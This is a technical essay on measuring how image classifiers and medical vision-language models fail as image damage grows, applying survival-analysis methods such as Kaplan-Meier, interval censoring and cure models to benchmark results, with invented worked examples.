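### What happened to the classifiers

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. They summarised each with the *relative corruption error*, which compares a model's loss of accuracy with that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

relative corruption error = Σ (E_s − E_0) for the model / Σ (E_s − E_0) for AlexNet

E_s is the error rate at severity s, and E_0 is the error rate on the unaltered images. For each nuisance, the extra errors are added up over all severities, and the final score is the average over the 14 nuisances. A model that loses half as much accuracy as AlexNet scores 0.5.

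| Model | Accuracy at severity 0 | Accuracy at severity 2.5 | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.926 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.686 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.610 |
| VMamba-B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.574 |
| ConvNeXt V2-H | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.553 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.228 |

*Selected results from Dünkel and colleagues. Accuracy is an average over all nuisances.*

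Among the first five models, which have similar sizes and the same training data, VMamba did best. It uses a newer design called a state-space model. Larger models usually lost less accuracy, but size no longer explained this advantage once the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The last two rows show why this score can't replace a failure threshold. CLIP ViT-L/14 has by far the better relative error, but ConvNeXt V2-H is more accurate at every severity tested. CLIP's accuracy drops little partly because it starts lower. If a buyer requires 83% accuracy, CLIP falls short at severity 2.5, while ConvNeXt V2-H has no recorded threshold.

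Dünkel and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that DINOv1 is the best of several methods for training a model before it learns the labels, but it is unclear from their figures whether it is better than a rival method, MoCo v3. The main comparison gives DINOv1 a relative error of 0.636, while the full list in the supplement gives 0.676, slightly worse than MoCo v3's 0.669. The supplement's accuracy figures for DINOv1 are also inconsistent, because a fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is listed as a loss of 0.04.

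For some nuisances, the ranking of the models changed with severity. Under painting style, ViT lost less accuracy than the others at low severity and more at high severity. The ranking stayed the same at every severity under cartoon style. Two models counted as tied if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlapped, which is a fairly loose test of a difference in rank.

Failure points show how suddenly a model fails, which average accuracy hides. Failures accumulated gradually as snow became more severe, but under cartoon style most occurred around severity 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet class and a fox that looks enough like a cartoon may get that label. How suddenly failures increase can also depend on the model. Under painting style, DeiT3's failures rose gradually, whereas ConvNeXt's rose sharply at severity 1.5.

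A slider setting can't be read as an amount of real weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs, and tested it on generated images of the same kinds of objects. Accuracy stayed near 95% up to severity 1.5 and began to fall at 2. On OOD-CV's photographs, accuracy was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog (with only 24 photographs of fog), lower than at any slider setting up to 3. The researchers attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and hidden objects. That is plausible, but real snow often causes such difficulties, and a threshold measured with the sliders doesn't account for them.

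### The survivors missing from the histograms

In CNS-Bench, an image's failure point is the smallest severity s at which the classifier's answer f(X(s)) differs from the correct class c, where X(s) is the image at severity s. An image classified correctly at every tested severity has no recorded failure point. Dünkel and colleagues plot failure points as histograms with bars from 0.5 to 2.5, with no bar for these images. The histograms also have no bar for severity 0, although the classifiers listed in the supplement got between 6% and 19% of the images wrong at that severity.

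The paper also defines the bars in two incompatible ways. The formula counts each picture once, at its first failure, but the accompanying text describes a bar as the number of pictures the classifier got wrong at that severity. By the second definition, a picture misclassified from 1.5 upwards would count three times, at 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

The plots fit the formula much better. If the bars counted all errors, the tallest one under cartoon style should be at severity 2.5, where models make the most errors, but it is around 1.5. The bars also seem too short to count all errors. ViT got 31% of the pictures wrong at severity 2.5, averaged over all nuisances, but in the supplement's 14 failure-point plots, one for each nuisance, no axis has a label above 0.15. So the bars almost certainly count first failures, though only the researchers' code could confirm this.

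The same kind of histogram, drawn for the invented models A, B and C, shows what a reader loses without the survivors. A's bars would show 10, 10, 15, 15 and 10 photographs, and B's would show 2, 3, 10, 20 and 35. If the tester converts these counts to shares of all failures, half of B's failures are at level 5, compared with a sixth of A's. B then looks better, and the plot doesn't show that A has 40 survivors and B has 30. C made no errors, so its histogram is empty.

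Two extra bars solve this, one for images the model got wrong at level 0 and one for images it still got right at the highest tested level. For CNS-Bench, the published accuracies give an upper limit on the second bar. The large version of DINOv2 classified 86% of the images correctly at severity 2.5, so at most 86% never failed, and fewer if it had misclassified some of those images at a lower severity.

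### Medical images under 14 steps of damage

Hao and Floresca kept much fuller records in their study of medical vision-language models. They used three data sets: APTOS, retinal photographs to grade for diabetic eye disease; HAM10000, images of skin lesions to diagnose; and VQA-RAD, yes-or-no questions about radiology images. They damaged each image with noise and, separately, with blur. The damage increases from level 1 to level 13. Level 14 is a plain black image, so it is a control rather than a further increase in noise or blur.

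The models could also abstain by choosing an "I don't know" option. Hao and Floresca record an image's first failure at the first level where the model no longer gives the correct answer, so abstaining counts as a failure for this purpose.

The model's threshold, called the breaking threshold, is the first level of damage at which its share of confident, correct answers falls as low as the score from always giving the most common answer. That score is 25% on the APTOS sample, 18.5% on HAM10000 and 50% on VQA-RAD. The estimate uses a sample of up to 64 qualifying cases per correct answer. A model whose share never falls that low gets no threshold, but MedGemma's did in all six combinations of data set and damage.

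| Data set and damage | Breaking threshold | Bootstrap 95% interval | With other definitions | With other answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS, noise | 4 | 4 to 4 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| APTOS, blur | 7 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 6 to 7 |
| HAM10000, noise | 3 | 3 to 3 | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| HAM10000, blur | 5 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| VQA-RAD, noise | 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 10 | 8 to 12 |
| VQA-RAD, blur | 7 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 |

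*Results for MedGemma from Hao and Floresca. The bootstrap interval comes from redrawing the cases at random 2,000 times and recalculating the threshold.*

The thresholds depended far more on how they were defined than on which cases were sampled. Redrawing the cases moved the threshold by more than one level in at most 0.6% of draws, and four random noise patterns gave identical thresholds. But for skin images under noise, counting every correct answer, instead of only confident ones, raises the threshold from 3 to 10. At level 3, the model was right in 36.4% of cases but both confident and right in only 14.5%. The same threshold drops to 1 if the reference is the most common answer among all qualifying cases instead of only those sampled.

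Listing the answer options in a different order also moved the threshold for VQA-RAD under noise from 8 to 12. With the order reversed, only 39.6% of the sampled skin images were still confidently correct without any damage, so the set of qualifying cases changed too. Shrinking the images to the model's input size before damaging them instead of afterwards moved the thresholds by one or two levels. Anyone who quotes a threshold from this study needs to include the definition and the prompt.

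Hao and Floresca also sorted the cases into six types by the full series of answers from level 0 to level 14. They use the term "mirage" when a model keeps answering after the threshold instead of abstaining.

| Type of series | APTOS noise / blur | HAM10000 noise / blur | VQA-RAD noise / blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent correct: right at every level | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 32 |
| Direct mirage: turns wrong and stays wrong | 0 / 0 | 204 / 233 | 27 / 20 |
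| Correct recovery: fails, then is right again | 0 / 0 | 64 / 64 | 42 / 47 |
| Mirage dissolves: turns wrong, then abstains for good | 158 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Consistent abstention: goes straight to abstaining | 86 / 133 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 13 |
| Oscillatory: switches between kinds of failure | 12 / 49 | 78 / 49 | 6 / 12 |
| Total | 256 / 256 | 346 / 346 | 128 / 128 |

*Counts for MedGemma from Hao and Floresca, including the black image at level 14.*

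Most of the recoveries in this table are spurious. When the skin images turned black, MedGemma diagnosed all 346 as actinic keratosis. That was correct for 64 of them, and those are the 64 recoveries. Without the black image, the recoveries in VQA-RAD fall from 42 to 2 under noise and from 47 to 20 under blur. The skin images still show 50 recoveries under noise and 29 under blur, but the correct diagnosis for all of these is benign keratosis, and at level 13 the model was already giving nearly every image the same answer. Before treating a recovery as a sign of robustness, a tester should check whether the model gives every image the same answer.

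The survivors warrant similar suspicion. In VQA-RAD, the model answered 37 cases under noise and 32 under blur correctly at every level, including the black image. A correct answer about a black image can't come from the image. The right answer was "No" in 34 of the 37 cases and 28 of the 32, and "No" was the model's most frequent answer to black images. These cases meet the definition of a survivor, but they contain no evidence about how much noise or blur the model can tolerate. A black image is a useful addition to any test because it helps identify such cases and requires only one extra run per case.

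The counts also depend on how the researchers coded uncertain answers. They treated a preferred answer with a probability below 50% as an abstention if it was correct but as an error if it was wrong. When they treated both as abstentions, direct mirages among skin images under noise fell from 204 to 127, and oscillatory cases rose from 78 to 155. The counts for the other two data sets barely changed.

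All these results come from MedGemma, the only one of the three models with enough qualifying cases to analyse. LLaVA-Med had only 24, and it gave the same answer to nearly every image. Ovis had none. It abstained on all the APTOS images and on 98.6% of the VQA-RAD questions, and it chose the first option every time in a sample of skin images. Neither model has a breaking threshold because neither performed well enough for the test to begin, whereas the invented model C has none because it never failed. A table of thresholds should mark these cases differently, such as "above 5" for C and "did not qualify" for Ovis, because a blank cell could mean either.

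## Estimating the survival curve when some images never fail

A finished test record has an interval such as (2, 3] for each image that failed and an entry such as "above 5" for each image that survived. A buyer who wants one typical failure point per model can't average these entries directly, so the tester needs a method that weights the survivors properly.

### Dropping or capping the survivors

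One shortcut is to leave out the survivors and average the rest, counting each failure at the level where it appeared. For the invented model A, this gives

(10 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 15 × 3 + 15 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 60 = 185 / 60 = 3.08.

For B, the average is 293 / 70 = 4.19. C has no failures, so its average would be 0 / 0, and the best of the three models has no score.

The average can also fall when a model improves. Suppose A's developers correct its errors on the ten photographs it first misclassified at level 5, so that 50 photographs survive instead of 40. The other 50 failure points add up to 135, so the average drops from 3.08 to 2.70.

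The other shortcut is to score every survivor as 5. A then averages 3.85, B 4.43 and C 5. This at least puts C first, but the averages are restricted means with a cap of 5, not mean failure points, because every higher failure point counts as 5. A's true mean could be much higher, since its 40 survivors might fail only in far heavier snow than the test contained. The improved version of A would still score 3.85, because a photograph that fails at level 5 counts the same as one that survives.

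A restricted mean is a legitimate statistic as long as the tester states the cap. With a cap of 3 instead of 5, A's mean is 2.70 and B's is 2.93, so the gap shrinks from 0.58 to 0.23.

The standard ImageNet-C score is closely related to the restricted mean. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) defines a classifier's corruption error as the sum of its error rates over the five severity levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. For the invented model A, the sum is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.75. Subtracting this from 5 gives 3.25, which is A's restricted mean if each failure counts at the last level the model got right. The two match exactly only if the model makes no errors at level 0 and never classifies an image correctly after getting it wrong at a lower level. Like any restricted mean, the score does not measure performance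 above level 5.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

To be right at every level up to 5, a photograph must get through level 1, then level 2, and so on. The probability of getting through all five is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, given success so far. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* calculates each of these probabilities from the photographs still in the test at that level. If n_s photographs reach level s without an error, and d_s of them fail there, then

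S(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s).

Statisticians call n_s the number *at risk*. For A, the calculation up to level 5 is

90/100 × 80/90 × 65/80 × 50/65 × 40/50 = 40/100 = 0.40.

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the share of survivors. Tichy (2026), in *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units*, shows that, in general, the estimator equals this share if no unit leaves the study before it fails. The same cancellation works up to the highest tested level when every photograph goes through the same levels. The tester can then get the same estimate by dividing the number of survivors by the total number of photographs.

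It adds nothing for C either. Every factor is 100/100, so the curve stays at 1.00 through level 5. A test of only ten photographs with no errors would give the same flat line, so C's curve needs a confidence bound.

Kaplan and Meier published the method in 1958, and it is now standard in medicine and engineering. Strictly speaking, a tester with numbered severity levels calculates the version for grouped data, which Wang and colleagues call a life table. No published study seems to apply either version to the failure points of images on a severity scale, so this section borrows the method from those other fields.

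The closest work measures time instead of severity. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, fitted survival models to the time an attacker needs to make an image classifier fail, and noted that very little research of this kind exists in machine learning. Deeper networks lasted slightly longer, but mostly because they take longer to run, which slows the attacker down. Severity doesn't have this problem, because the amount of snow added to an image doesn't depend on how fast the classifier runs. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival models to language models under adversarial attack.

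### When photographs leave the test early

The estimator becomes useful when images leave the test at different levels without having failed. This may happen when a filter removes images in which the object has disappeared, or when some images come from a collection with fewer levels. *SwordBench* omits level 5 for every image, so the plain share still works up to level 4. If a tester combined those images with others tested to level 5, the plain share would no longer work at that level.

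Generated pictures are often removed at high severity. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) plotted accuracy against how far a picture had moved in an image generator's internal space. It left out the largest distances because the pictures there were worse and too few remained to measure accuracy reliably.

In this invented example, model A is tested on the same 100 photographs, but 16 of them have no usable pictures above level 2, and another 10 have none above level 4.

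| Level | At risk | First failures | Share getting through | S(s) | Leave after this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 12 | 0.813 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 12 | 0.769 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.40 | 24 survivors |

*Invented data: model A when 26 photographs leave the test early.*

After level 2, 80 photographs have been classified without error, but 16 of them are removed from testing, so only 64 are at risk at level 3. The estimated curve is the same as the curve from the complete data because the removed photographs were typical of those that stayed. At level 5 the correct value is 0.40, and the simpler methods all miss it. Excluding the 26 photographs removed by then gives 24/74, or 0.32. Counting them as failures gives 0.24, and counting them as survivors gives 0.50.

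Tichy shows that the result can also be read as a sum over individual photographs, where each one that leaves early contributes its estimated probability of surviving to the end. For the 16 photographs that left at level 2, that probability is S(5)/S(2) = 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, so they count as 8 survivors. For the 10 that left after level 4, it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so they also count as 8. Adding the 24 actual survivors gives 40 out of 100.

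Tichy proves that the estimated survival curve doesn't change when a tester adds photographs that leave the test before any other has failed. Adding photographs that exist only in their unaltered form therefore can't strengthen a result.

CNS-Bench instead keeps only complete series. Among the labelled pictures that Dünkel and colleagues used to check their filter, this rule would discard at least 796 (27%) of the good pictures at severity 1. A tester using the Kaplan-Meier estimator could keep those series. If the classifier had not failed by the last usable severity in a series, the tester would record its failure threshold as "above" that severity.

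### When the filter removes the hard photographs

All of this assumes that, at each level, the photographs that leave the test are as likely to fail at higher levels as those that stay. Statisticians call this *non-informative censoring*.

A filter can easily break this assumption. Suppose it again removes 16 photographs after level 2, and no others leave early, but 12 of the 16 would have failed at level 3 and the other 4 at level 4. Of the 64 that remain, 3 fail at level 3, 11 at level 4 and 10 at level 5. The estimated curve is 0.76, 0.63 and 0.50 at these levels, but the correct values are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. With a requirement of 75%, the filter moves the model threshold from level 3 to level 4, although the model is the same. At level 5, the estimate is even slightly worse than the 0.48 (40/84) obtained by leaving out the 16 photographs.

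The labelled pictures from CNS-Bench suggest how large the effect could be. Dünkel and colleagues accepted a picture without human review if DINOv2 and at least one of three other classifiers labelled it correctly and it also matched its text description well. At severity 2.5, 1,729 pictures passed. People reviewed the other 1,237 and accepted 381. A filter that kept only the automatically accepted pictures would have lost 18% of the good pictures at severity 2.5, but only 3% at severity 1. The losses would be greatest where classifiers fail most, and would consist largely of pictures that at least one classifier had trouble with.

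The finished benchmark uses a better filter, which Dünkel and colleagues built without any model trained on ImageNet to avoid favouring the classifiers under test. But all four of the filter's checks use CLIP or DINOv2, and the benchmark also tests classifiers built on those two models. The filter tends to remove pictures that CLIP or DINOv2 no longer matches to the original class, and those classifiers may be the ones that would get these pictures wrong. Classifiers built on CLIP or DINOv2 have the ten lowest relative corruption errors in the full list. Much of this lead is probably real, since DINOv2 also did well on ImageNet-C, which has no such filter, but the filter could account for some of it.

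A tester usually can't detect the problem from the record alone, because different relationships between leaving and failing can produce exactly the same observed data. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) explain this in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*. Their medical example is a patient whose worsening health makes both dropping out and dying more likely. Similarly, in an image test, a small or faint object makes both the filter and the classifier more likely to reject the picture.

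Image testers have an advantage over doctors because a removed picture still exists. They can take a random sample of the removed pictures, ask people which ones still show the object, and run the classifier on those. Dünkel and colleagues have not published all the pictures their filter removed, so outside researchers can't fully repeat this check for CNS-Bench.

### Worst-case bounds

If the tester can't check the removed photographs, they can still calculate the lowest and highest curves that fit the record. The lowest curve comes from counting every photograph removed early as a failure at the next level, and the highest from counting them all as survivors. For the first example, in which 26 photographs were removed early, the results are as follows.

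| Level | Lowest possible S(s) | Kaplan-Meier | Highest possible S(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

*Invented data: model A when 26 photographs leave the test early.*

The distance between the bounds at each level is the share of photographs that left before that level without failing. This share is 0.16 at levels 3 and 4 and 0.26 at level 5. In the example where the filter removed the hard photographs, the bounds at level 5 are 0.40 and 0.56. The correct value is 0.40, so survival can be as low as the lower bound.

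The bounds are sometimes enough to determine the model threshold. With a requirement of 75%, the threshold in the table is level 3 whichever curve is correct, because even the highest curve falls to 0.68 there. With a requirement of 60%, the threshold could be level 3 or level 4, and the tester would have to examine the removed photographs to find out which.

When many photographs are missing, the bounds are too wide to be useful. In CNS-Bench, fewer than half of the 70,000 series passed the filter. On the series that passed, the large version of DINOv2 had an accuracy of 86% at severity 2.5. Its accuracy over all the series would be 39% if it had got every removed series wrong and 94% if it had got them all right. This range is wider than it should be, since many of the removed pictures no longer showed the object and so had no correct answer. The bounds should cover only the removed pictures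 in which people could still recognise the object.

Komiyama and Matsuda found similar limits when they used worst-case bounds to rank models that predict survival times. The observed data alone was enough to support the usual ranking for only one of their three data sets, on mortgage prepayments, where little of the data was censored.

### Failures known only to lie in an interval

The calculations so far place each failure at a single level. That works on a complete grid, where, for example, the model is seen to be right about a photograph at level 2 and wrong at level 3. It stops working if a picture in the middle of a series is missing. If the level-2 picture is unusable and the model was right at level 1 and wrong at level 3, the failure point lies in (1, 3], and the tester can't tell whether it is in (1, 2] or (2, 3].

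*Turnbull's estimator* handles such overlapping intervals. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* describes it as a repetition of two steps. Let p_j be the current estimate of the share of failure points in grid interval j. The first step divides each photograph among the grid intervals that fit its record, in proportion to their current shares:

w_ij = p_j / (sum of p over all the intervals that fit photograph i).

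The second step sets each new p_j to the average of w_ij over all photographs. The tester repeats the two steps until the shares stop changing.

With complete data, A has 10 failures in (1, 2] and 15 in (2, 3]. Suppose the level-2 picture is missing for 5 of these 25 photographs. The record then has 8 failures in (1, 2], 12 in (2, 3] and 5 in (1, 3]. The calculation starts with equal shares, so it first splits the 5 uncertain photographs evenly between the two shorter intervals.

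| Round | Failures in (1, 2] | Failures in (2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 | 12 + 2.5 = 14.5 |
| 2 | 8 + 2.1 = 10.1 | 12 + 2.9 = 14.9 |
| 3 | 8 + 2.02 = 10.02 | 12 + 2.98 = 14.98 |
| Limit | 10 | 15 |

*Invented data: Turnbull's estimator for 25 of model A's failures, 5 of which have a missing picture.*

The second round divides the 5 photographs in the ratio 10.5 to 14.5, and the rounds continue until the counts reach the original 10 and 15. As with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, this works only if the pictures are missing for reasons unrelated to failure. On a complete grid, each photograph fits exactly one interval, so Turnbull's estimator finishes in one round and again gives the plain shares.

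*Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* tests the estimator on simulated data with 50 to 500 subjects and concludes that it recovered the true curve better than the alternatives. But the summary table gives the relevant error measure only for Turnbull's estimator, so readers can't use the table to compare it with the others.

### The restricted mean as a range

Turnbull's estimator gives the share of failure points in each interval but not where they lie within it. A's 15 failures in (2, 3] could all lie just above 2, or all at 3. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* warns that treating the midpoint or the upper end of an interval as the exact failure point can cause severe bias.

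The restricted mean shows how much this matters. It equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to the cap, which is also how Meyers and colleagues define their "expected survival time", with the latest time observed as the cap. The test gives the height of the curve only at whole levels. Between two levels, the curve can be no higher than its value at the first and no lower than its value at the second, so the area for A has these limits:

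- Upper limit: S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + S(4) = 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 3.85
- Lower limit: S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + S(4) + S(5) = 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 3.25

The same sums for B give 4.43 and 3.73. The second shortcut's figures, 3.85 and 4.43, are therefore the upper limits of the two ranges. Both limits for C are 5 because it has no failures whose position is uncertain.

The ranges for A and B overlap between 3.73 and 3.85. A could have the higher restricted mean only if nearly all its failures lay near the tops of their intervals and nearly all of B's lay near the bottoms. That seems very unlikely, since both models were tested on the same photographs with the same snow. Placing each failure at the midpoint of its interval gives 3.55 for A and 4.08 for B, a reasonable summary if the tester also reports the ranges. Testing extra levels between the existing ones would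 narrow the ranges.

These limits account only for the gaps between levels, not for the uncertainty from testing just 100 photographs. They also depend on how the tester numbered the levels.

### Which medians and quantiles the test reaches

The median failure point is the severity by which half the photographs have failed. It doesn't require a cap, and a survivor counts only as part of the upper half, no matter how much more snow it could tolerate. Other quantiles use a different share. The tester finds each one at the first severity on the survival curve where at least that share has failed.

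| Share of photographs that have failed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0, 1] | (2, 3] | above 5 |
| 25% | (2, 3] | (3, 4] | above 5 |
| 50% (median) | (3, 4] | (4, 5] | above 5 |
| 70% | above 5 | (4, 5] | above 5 |
| 75% | above 5 | above 5 | above 5 |

*Invented data: quantiles of the failure point for models A, B and C.*

A's median is level 4, by which exactly 50 of the 100 photographs have failed. Its 70% quantile is unknown because only 60 photographs fail by level 5, the highest level tested. C has no failures by level 5, so even its 1% quantile is unknown. Estimating a median for C would require an assumption about its survival curve above level 5, such as that it follows a Weibull curve or that some fraction of photographs never fail.

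A quantile is almost the same as a model threshold. The 25% quantile corresponds to a 75% accuracy requirement, and both are at level 3 for A and level 4 for B. They differ when accuracy exactly equals the requirement. At level 4, A has an accuracy of 0.50, so half its photographs have failed and the median is in (3, 4]. But A still meets a 50% requirement at that level and first falls short at level 5.

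Photographs that leave the test early can also make a quantile uncertain. When 26 of them left, the lowest possible curve for A fell from 0.52 at level 3 to 0.40 at level 4, which puts the median in (3, 4]. The highest possible curve was at 0.56 at level 4 and reached 0.50 at level 5, which puts the median in (4, 5]. If the tester doesn't know why those photographs left, they can say only that A's median lies in (3, 5].

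## What can be said beyond the highest tested level

Model A's survival curve ends at 0.40 at level 5, but a camera may be used in heavier snow. Any prediction beyond level 5 requires assuming a shape for the curve. Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026), in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, warn that the usual models for this part of a survival curve become unstable when few units have failed. In the examples below, people can still recognise the objects at levels 7 and 10. Predictions at those levels would be meaningless if they couldn't.

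### The likelihood of a grid record

A tester who assumes a shape for the curve still has to find the version of it that best fits the data. The usual criterion is the *likelihood*, the probability that a given curve assigns to the record the tester obtained. For the invented model A, it is the product of the probabilities for all 100 photographs, such as S(2) − S(3) for a failure between levels 2 and 3 and S(5) for a survivor:

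L = [S(0) − S(1)]¹⁰ × [S(1) − S(2)]¹⁰ × [S(2) − S(3)]¹⁵ × [S(3) − S(4)]¹⁵ × [S(4) − S(5)]¹⁰ × S(5)⁴⁰

Jaenada, Pardo and Prajapat (2026), in *Robust inference for cyclic-stress accelerated life tests under interval monitoring*, apply the same formula to equipment that engineers inspect only at fixed times. They warn that a few misrecorded units can badly distort the curve fitted by maximum likelihood. A few mislabeled photographs could distort the curve from an image test in the same way.

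Because L is tiny, statisticians work with its logarithm, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. The highest possible log-likelihood is −162.64, for a curve that matches A's shares exactly at every level.

### Two curves for model A

Engineers often use the Weibull and lognormal curves for failure times. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest both for AI systems. With severity in place of time, they are:

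- Weibull: S(s) = exp(−(s/η)^β)
- Lognormal: S(s) = 1 − Φ((ln s − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

In the Weibull curve, η is the severity by which 63% of the photographs have failed, and β above 1 means the remaining photographs fail at an increasing rate as severity rises. The best fit for A has η = 5.33 and β = 1.415. The best lognormal fit has μ = 1.40 and σ = 0.99, so the median failure point is at about level 4.

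| Curve fitted to A | Log-likelihood | S(5) | S(7) | S(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | −163.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Lognormal | −164.8 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Weibull, levels relabelled 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | −166.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

*Invented data: model A. The last two columns are predictions beyond the test.*

The Weibull and lognormal curves nearly agree at level 5, but at level 10 the lognormal curve predicts that twice as many photographs will still be classified correctly. A's record isn't enough to tell which curve is right. A mismatch at least as large as the one in the record would occur in about 67% of tests if the Weibull curve were correct and in 23% if the lognormal curve were, and neither percentage is low enough to reject the curve.

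Engineers have the same difficulty with physical products. Martín (2026), in *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model*, cites a test of 100 units in which four types of curve, including these two, fitted well, with corresponding figures of 67% to 80%. The usual check compares each interval separately, so it is unlikely to detect a small error that runs in the same direction over several intervals. Martín's alternative adds up the discrepancies from one inspection to the next and detects a wrong curve more often, but it still checks the curve only within the range of the test.

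Renumbering the levels also changes any prediction beyond the tested range. The third row of the table uses the same photographs and the Weibull formula again, but with severity labels that triple at each level. Continuing the tripling gives level 7 the label 729 and level 10 the label 19,683. The curve now predicts that almost no photographs will still be classified correctly at level 10. Its fit is worse, but not bad enough for the usual 5% test to reject it.

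### A group of photographs that never fail

Under both the Weibull and lognormal curves, every photograph fails eventually if the snow gets heavy enough. Some photographs might never fail, for example because the object is large and has an unmistakable shape. Medical statisticians have a model for the equivalent case, in which a treatment cures some patients and the disease never returns. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe its usual form, the mixture cure model. In the notation used here,

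S(s) = p + (1 − p) S₀(s).

The *never-fail fraction* p is the share of photographs that the model would classify correctly at every severity, and S₀(s) is the survival curve for the rest. As severity rises, S₀(s) falls towards 0, so S(s) levels off at p.

When S₀ is a Weibull curve, the best fit for model A has p = 0, which makes the mixture identical to the plain Weibull. The data thus provide no evidence for a never-fail group, but very little against one, as the table shows. Each row uses a fixed p and the Weibull curve that best fits the other photographs.

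| Never-fail fraction p | Log-likelihood | S(5) | S(7) | S(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Weibull) | −163.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | −163.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | −164.03 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | −165.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

*Invented data: the mixture model fitted to model A.*

Statisticians usually rule out a value at the 95% level when it lowers the log-likelihood by more than 1.92 from its maximum. A never-fail fraction of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.60, while 0.4 lowers it by slightly more than 1.92. A tester can therefore rule out that all 40 survivors would never fail, but not that 30 of them would never fail. The predicted fraction of models surviving at level 10 is 0.09 with no never-fail group and 0.30 with a never-fail fraction of 0.3, and both curves fit the test results.

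This happens because p and the upper part of S₀ can compensate for each other. If p rises, a steeper S₀ can keep S(s) almost the same up to level 5, and the curves separate only at higher levels. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two requirements. The formula must give a different curve for each combination of p and S₀, which it does when S₀ is Weibull or lognormal. The data must also extend far enough to distinguish those curves, and A's data do not.

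A common way to choose between models is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, with lower scores being better. The plain Weibull has two parameters and scores 330.9. A mixture with three parameters would score 331.3 even if it matched A's record perfectly, so the plain Weibull would still have the lower score. Not finding a never-fail group in a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

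Even a good estimate of p would not identify which photographs would never fail. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that the model describes proportions in a population and is not a tool for classifying individuals. If p is 0.3, about three-quarters of A's survivors would never fail, but the estimate would not show whether the fox photograph is one of them.

### What a flat end of the curve shows

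The usual sign of a never-fail group is a survival curve that stops falling before it reaches zero. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The last event occurred more than a year before the end, so the curve finished with a long flat stretch. When they cut the data off at one year, the curve was still falling where it ended. A's curve is also still falling where it ends, because ten photographs fail at the last level.

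A flat stretch of the curve can also mislead. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging flatness by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the share of cured patients. In image tests, the tester also chooses the distance between levels, so if level 6 adds only a few snowflakes to level 5, the curve will be nearly flat between them whether or not any photograph would fail in a blizzard. Filtering out difficult pictures can also flatten the curve.

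The formal condition, *sufficient follow-up*, is that the test must extend past the point by which every unit that can fail has failed. Otherwise, a surviving unit that would never fail looks the same in the data as one that would fail a little later. The condition can't strictly hold under a Weibull or lognormal curve, since some failures lie beyond any finite level. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) therefore uses a weaker version, "practically" sufficient follow-up, which requires only that a failure after the end of the study be very unlikely. Its statistical test also assumes that failures among the units that can fail are not becoming more frequent near the end of the study.

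A widely known test, by Maller and Zhou, measures the distance from the last failure to the end of the study. It then counts the failures N within the same distance before the last failure and calculates

α = (1 − N/n)ⁿ,

where n is the number of units. A value below 0.05 indicates sufficient follow-up. For model A, the last failure and the end of the test are both at level 5, so N = 0 and α = 1, and the test finds no evidence of sufficient follow-up.

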